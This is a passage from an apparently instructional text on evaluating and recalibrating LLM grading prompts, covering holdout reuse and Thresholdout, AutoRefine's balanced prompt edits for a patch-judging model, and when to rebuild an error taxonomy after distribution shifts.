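The new prompt corrects 24 wrong verdicts but gets 8 wrong that were previously right, a gain of 4 points with a 95% interval of about 1.3 to 6.7. It nearly halves the false passes. It corrects five false fails but creates five others, so it rejects as many correct answers as before.

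### Using a test set more than once

If the test result is disappointing, the evaluator will be tempted to edit the prompt and test it again. Each new attempt uses information from the previous score, so the test set gradually becomes another set for choosing prompts.

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) used random data to show how reusing a holdout set can cause overfitting. They generated 20,000 records, each with 10,000 random measurements and a label chosen by chance. They used half of the records to build a classifier and half to check it. They selected measurements that correlated with the label in both halves and built a classifier from the 500 that looked strongest. It scored over 63% on both halves, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. Ordinary cross-validation would not have solved the problem,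 because they would still have used the same data to choose the measurements and check the result.

Their solution, called Thresholdout, puts a program between the analyst and the reserved data. Applied to prompts, it would work like this:

1. The evaluator submits a prompt, and the program compares its accuracy on the working cases with its accuracy on the reserved ones.
2. If the two are close, for example within about 4 points, the program returns only the accuracy on the working cases.
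3. If they are further apart, it returns the reserved accuracy with a little random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. The evaluator therefore learns very little about the reserved cases unless a prompt has overfitted. In the random-data experiment, this kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%.

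The mathematical guarantee needs far more data than most evaluators have. By the paper's formula, keeping ten estimates within 10 points of the truth with 95% confidence would take about a million labelled answers, even with a budget of one. The experiment used looser settings than the proof requires and still needed 10,000 reserved records.

A simpler idea from the same paper is more practical for a grader. A colleague keeps the test labels and answers only yes or no to a question agreed in advance, such as whether accuracy is at least 90%. With three such answers, a fixed editing procedure can produce at most eight different final prompts. If each prompt had a 0.5% chance of a seriously misleading test score, the chance that the final prompt's score is misleading would be at most 8 × 0.5%, or 4%. Giving an exact score after each attempt reveals much more and protects less against overfitting.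 With only a few hundred labels, labeling new answers for a second test is still safest.

### AutoRefine's balanced edits

AutoRefine, the system Shahidi and colleagues used in their audit of labels, has several guards in its editing loop. In each round, a judge marks about 125 software patches. Whenever the judge disagrees with a patch's label, a model reads the judge's reasoning and proposes edits. The model must pair each new reason to fail a patch with a reason to pass one, so that the judge doesn't drift towards rejecting everything. A second model call applies the edits within a length limit. The loop runs for at most five rounds, and AutoRefine uses a separate set of patches to choose which version to keep.

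The researchers tested the final prompt on 85 other patches, of which 13 had failed hidden tests. This judge could compare each patch with a known correct one, so it had better evidence than the judges that saw only the patch. Scott's pi rose from 0.36 to 0.60. The judge caught 64% of the failures, up from 50%, and 68% of its fail verdicts were right, up from 42%.

This judge adds up points for five checks and fails any patch that scores below a cut-off, so the researchers also tried changing only the cut-off. Even the cut-off that worked best on the test patches gave a pi of only 0.42. The edited prompt did significantly better than the old prompt did with a cut-off tuned on the training patches.

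The result shows that editing a prompt in response to its errors can improve a judge on new cases. How much the balanced edits contributed is unknown, because there was no comparison without them. The loop also ran only once in this setting, and the judge caught only about two more of the 13 failing patches in the test.

### When to rebuild the taxonomy

Shahidi and colleagues also recalibrated a judge that was already in use. It checked code changes made by an AI agent that speeds up programs, and its prompt dated from an earlier version of the agent's workflow. They tuned a new prompt on more recent changes and compared the two prompts on changes they had not used for tuning or selection.

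| Scott's pi (correct verdicts) | Old prompt | Recalibrated prompt |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 current changes | 0.16 (10) | 0.51 (13) |
| 16 older changes | 0.50 (12) | −0.02 (8) |

Each prompt did better on the kind of change it had been tuned for. Three workflows had produced 12 of the 16 older changes but only 3 of the 17 current ones, so the two groups did differ. The prompts differed by only three verdicts on one group and four on the other, too few to be conclusive. On a larger set of 43 current changes, pi rose from 0.07 to 0.38 with the new prompt, though 26 of those changes had been used to select it.

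Testing only on current changes would have missed the loss on older ones. If both old and new kinds of answer still arrive, the evaluator should tune and test on a mixture of them or keep a separate prompt for each kind.

The evaluator should also rebuild the taxonomy from new errors after switching models, adding question types, grading a different group of students or AI systems, or changing the marking standard. A successful prompt edit also changes the mix of errors. In the invented test, the grader still makes 34 mistakes with the new prompt, and keyword errors may no longer be the largest group.

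Between such changes, experts can label a random sample of new answers at regular intervals. The evaluator then compares the two error rates with the earlier ones and tries to sort each new error using the existing definitions. The first taxonomy suggested that about 3% of new errors would be of an unseen kind. If 5 of the next 20 errors fit no category, something has probably changed, since even if the true share were 8%, there would be less than a 2% chance of seeing 5 or more.

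Definitions that still fit can stay in the rebuilt taxonomy, with new counts, and the old development cases that the grader now marks correctly can serve as controls for the next round of edits.
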